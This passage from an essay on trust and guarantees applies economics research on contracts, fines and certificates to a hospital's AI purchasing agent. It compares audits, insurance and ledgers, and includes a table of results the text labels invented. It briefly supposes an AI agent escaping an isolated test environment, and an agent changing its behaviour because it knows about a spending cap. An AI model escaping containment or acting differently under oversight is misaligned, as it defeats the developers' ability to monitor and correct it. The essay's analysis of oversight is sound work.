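The third thesis is that guarantees can do harm. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published a well-known experiment on this in 2006. One participant, the principal, could either set a minimum for what another, the agent, had to do, or leave the agent free. On average, agents did less when the principal set a minimum. Falk and Kosfeld attributed this to the agents feeling mistrusted.

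Control can backfire when people resent it. In a hypothetical warehouse, eight of ten workers would freely pack 20 boxes an hour and the other two would pack none, for an average of 16. Their manager sets a minimum of five. If the eight don't mind and keep packing 20, while the other two pack five, the average rises to 17. But if the eight resent the rule and each pack fewer than 18.75 boxes, the average falls below the original 16.

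The harm depends on how people understand the rule. In a later experiment with informal agreements, the harm disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides. A hospital that wants to inspect a supplier's warehouse might therefore let the supplier inspect the hospital's payment records.

Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites research, including work by Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck, which found that enforcement can undermine people's own motivation to cooperate. If so, moderate enforcement could be worse than either none or a lot. Suppose that 70 of 100 suppliers would deliver good gloves without any threat of a penalty, and that each could gain $1,000 by cheating. The hospital introduces a fine of $2,000 and catches 30% of cheats. Cheating then costs $600 on average, too little to deter the 30 dishonest suppliers. If 20 of the honest ones begin to see the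 fine as the price of cheating, only 50 will still deliver good gloves. If the hospital caught 60% of cheats, cheating would cost $1,200 on average, and all 100 suppliers would have a financial reason to be honest.

*Doing Away with Lawyers* (Magee, 2003), an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan's finding that binding contracts may reduce trust. It gives the example of two competitors that agree not to use a cheap but polluting process. If they only give their word and both keep it, their chief executives come to trust each other. If they sign a binding contract, each assumes that the other is complying because of the contract, even after years of good behaviour.

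Malhotra concluded that people who try to remove risk early in a relationship may find it harder to build the trust they need for bigger risks later. This directly challenges the second thesis. Robbins (2016) describes research in which constraints increase trust at first but undermine it in the long run. Robbins argues that constraints do increase trust, but only to the extent that people attribute the other party's good behaviour to the situation. If a hospital thinks its supplier delivers because of the contract, the contract will reassure it, but it will have little reason to keep trusting the supplier when the contract ends.

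The wording of a contract can also affect how the parties see each other. Weber and Bauman, in *The Cognitive and Behavioral Impact of Promotion and Prevention Contracts on Trust*, compared "promotion" contracts, which stress goals to reach, with "prevention" contracts, which stress failures to avoid. Promotion contracts led to stronger beliefs that the other party was benevolent. For example, a hospital could pay £1,000 for a delivery plus £50 if it is on time, or £1,050 minus £50 if it is late. The supplier gets the same money either way, but might see the hospital as friendlier under the first contract.

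Evidence from real firms is more favorable to contracts. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger studied whether formal contracts and good relations between firms are substitutes or complements. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* presents their work as a challenge to common assumptions in social science. One plausible reason contracts would build trust is that two firms have to discuss what each expects before they can write one, and so avoid some later quarrels. But firms that already get on well may also write better contracts, so it is hard to tell from existing relationships whether the good contracts or the good relations came first.

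### Whether the agent has to notice

These mechanisms do not all carry over to AI systems, because some of them work only if the party under control notices and minds.

| Mechanism | Who has to react | Does it carry over to an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Control signals distrust | The party under control | Only if the agent responds to being distrusted |
| A fine displaces conscience | The party facing the fine | Only if the agent has something like a conscience |
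| Good conduct gets credited to the rules | The observer | Yes |
| A friendly contract suggests goodwill | The observer | Yes, but it may mislead |
| Negotiation clarifies expectations | Both parties | Partly, if someone gives the agent the result |

Ordinary software, such as a payroll program, does not resent limits. If the ten warehouse workers were robots, the manager could set the minimum and expect an average of 17. A language model is a less certain case, because it learned from text in which people often resent supervision. An agent might write worse justifications or take less initiative if it is told that the hospital does not trust it and will check every order, whether or not it feels anything. The hospital could test this by giving the agent the same 200 orders with and without that message.

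People at the software firm and the suppliers can notice the guarantee. An engineer who has to justify every change to the agent's instructions may stop suggesting improvements. A guarantee can therefore damage the hospital's relations with the people who build and supply the agent, even if it has no effect on the agent itself.

Crediting good conduct to the rules happens in the observer's mind and requires nothing of the agent. It may also be the right conclusion. Suppose the hospital thinks its agent is equally likely to be careful or careless, where a careful agent never tries to overspend and a careless one tries to on 5% of orders. If the agent completes 50 orders without a cap and never overspends, the hospital can be about 93% sure that it is careful, because a careless agent would have only an 8% chance of such a record. If a cap silently blocks overspending, the hospital learns nothing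 from the same clean record and should remain only 50% sure.

The hospital can avoid this loss by recording every attempt that the cap blocks. Fifty orders without a blocked attempt would then support the same 93%, and the hospital would have risked nothing. This is the strongest argument for the second thesis in the case of AI, but it holds only if the agent would behave the same way without the cap. An agent that knows about the cap may never try to exceed it. The hospital could leave the cap out of the agent's instructions, but an agent that has run into the cap before may remember it.

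Malhotra's executives could not easily have done the same, because they could not see the temptations the other company had resisted. In this respect, guarantees may interfere less with learning about software than with learning about people.

### Testing a certificate

Guarantees also come as labels, such as a certificate that an auditor has examined an agent or a mark that its records are on a ledger. A label can raise people's trust in an agent without helping them judge whether it deserves that trust. A study of labels should therefore use the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed and vary the agent's performance as well as the label. The invented results below give the share of managers who would stop reviewing an agent's orders after a month with it.

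| | Accurate agent | Inaccurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| With a certificate | 70% | 65% |
| Without a certificate | 40% | 15% |

The certificate raised trust in the accurate agent by 30 percentage points and in the inaccurate agent by 50, an effect that a researcher who looked only at the accurate agent would miss. The gap in trust between the two agents shrank from 25 points without certificates to five when both had them. The managers had apparently looked at the certificate instead of the orders.

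Outside the experiment, a certifier decides which agents get a certificate, so the same effect on managers can improve or damage their judgement. If the certifier approves 90% of accurate agents and 10% of inaccurate ones, managers would stop reviewing 67% of accurate agents and 20% of inaccurate ones. The gap grows to 47 points, so managers are right to consider the certificate. If the certifier instead approves 80% of inaccurate agents, managers would stop reviewing 55% of them, and the gap would shrink to 12 points, less than with no certificates at all.

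A manager who treats a ledger mark as a sign of accuracy is like someone relying on a certifier who passes everybody. The mark shows only that an agent's records are unaltered, which can also be true of inaccurate agents and of the agents with doubtful ratings in the public registries.

People also respond to plain information. Nissenbaum cites a 1990s survey in which more than 72% of web users said they would give websites demographic data if the sites explained how they would use it. Such an explanation may have been good evidence about honest sites, but a dishonest site could have written one just as easily.

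Cheshire warns in *Online Trust, Trustworthiness, or Assurance?* against relying too much on security and assurance online. Protection against one danger can make people slow to notice another. For example, developers often test AI agents in isolated environments. If an agent escapes, their confidence in the infrastructure was misplaced, whether or not they trusted the agent. A careful developer would also plan for an escape.

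### Who checks whom

Ledgers are an alternative to older ways of making a stranger reliable. These methods differ in who does the checking and what happens when something goes wrong.

| Arrangement | Who checks whom | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger with stakes | Record-keepers check entries, and oracles report events | A program takes the stake |
| Audit that a law requires | An outside auditor checks the firm for a regulator | The regulator can order changes or fines, if the law allows |
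| Evaluators working inside a developer | Outsiders check the models and precautions | They can object or publish, if their terms allow |
| Liability | A court examines the firm's conduct after someone sues | The firm pays the injured party |
| Insurance | The insurer assesses the firm before covering it | The insurer pays, then raises the price or withdraws |
| Voluntary accord | The companies check themselves, or an auditor they appoint does | They may lose some reputation |

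Levy cites James Grimmelmann and Arvind Narayanan, who point out that ledger technology concentrates on preventing failures and does little to correct them. A smart lock can keep a thief out of a car, but it cannot be used to prosecute someone who smashes the car's window. If the hospital lost the secret key to its account in a fire, it could not claim its deposits on the ledger, whereas a bank would ask for other proof of ownership.

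Courts are better at correcting failures, but only for those who can use them. Levy notes that large organisations tend to win more often than small parties, partly because of court procedures. A patient injured by a bad catheter may never learn that an AI agent chose it, and would then have no reason to sue the firm that runs the agent. An audit could help her before the injury, even if she knew nothing about the agent.

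An auditor needs access and independence, and each can come at the expense of the other. Evaluators who work inside a developer can see models before release and ask engineers what went wrong. But the developer controls their access, and after a year they may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues. An auditor who visits once a year has weaker ties to the staff but sees less. A law could help by giving auditors a right of access and preventing the developer from dismissing them for an unwelcome report.

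An insurer sets a price based on its judgement of a firm's risk. If a firm has a 1% chance each year of causing a £1 million loss, the insurer must charge at least £10,000 a year to break even. If outside tests showed that better safeguards had halved the risk, the premium could fall to £5,000, which would give the firm a reason to pay for the tests and safeguards. A customer such as a hospital could learn something about the risk from the premium, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. But an insured firm has less to lose from carelessness, and an insurer with little experience of AI agents may misjudge the price.

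A voluntary accord usually supplies the least assurance. Companies can sign one quickly and may mean it, but because it has no legal force, it depends on their willingness to keep it and their fear of bad publicity. Some firms pass up profits that nobody would have noticed, so Schneier goes too far in calling corporations "precisely as immoral as the law and their reputations let them get away with". But a hospital cannot identify those firms from their signatures on an accord. An accord gives more assurance if it names an auditor whom the companies do not choose, requires that auditor to publish failures, and gives buyers a right to cancel their contracts when a failure is published.
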